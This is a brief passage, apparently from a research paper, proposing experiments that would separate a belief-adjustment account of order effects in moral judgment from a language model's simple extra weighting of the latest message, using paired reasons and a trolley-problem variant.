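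Giving a strong and a weak reason on the same side would help distinguish these explanations. The belief-adjustment model with a fixed standard predicts that the order of the two reasons won't matter, while a language model that simply gives the latest message extra weight should show an order effect. For trolley sequences, one could use Wiegmann and Okan's version of Push that saves nobody, which had no detectable effect on people's judgment of Switch. If this version made a language model judge Switch as harshly as the usual version does, the model's order effect would need a different explanation from people's.
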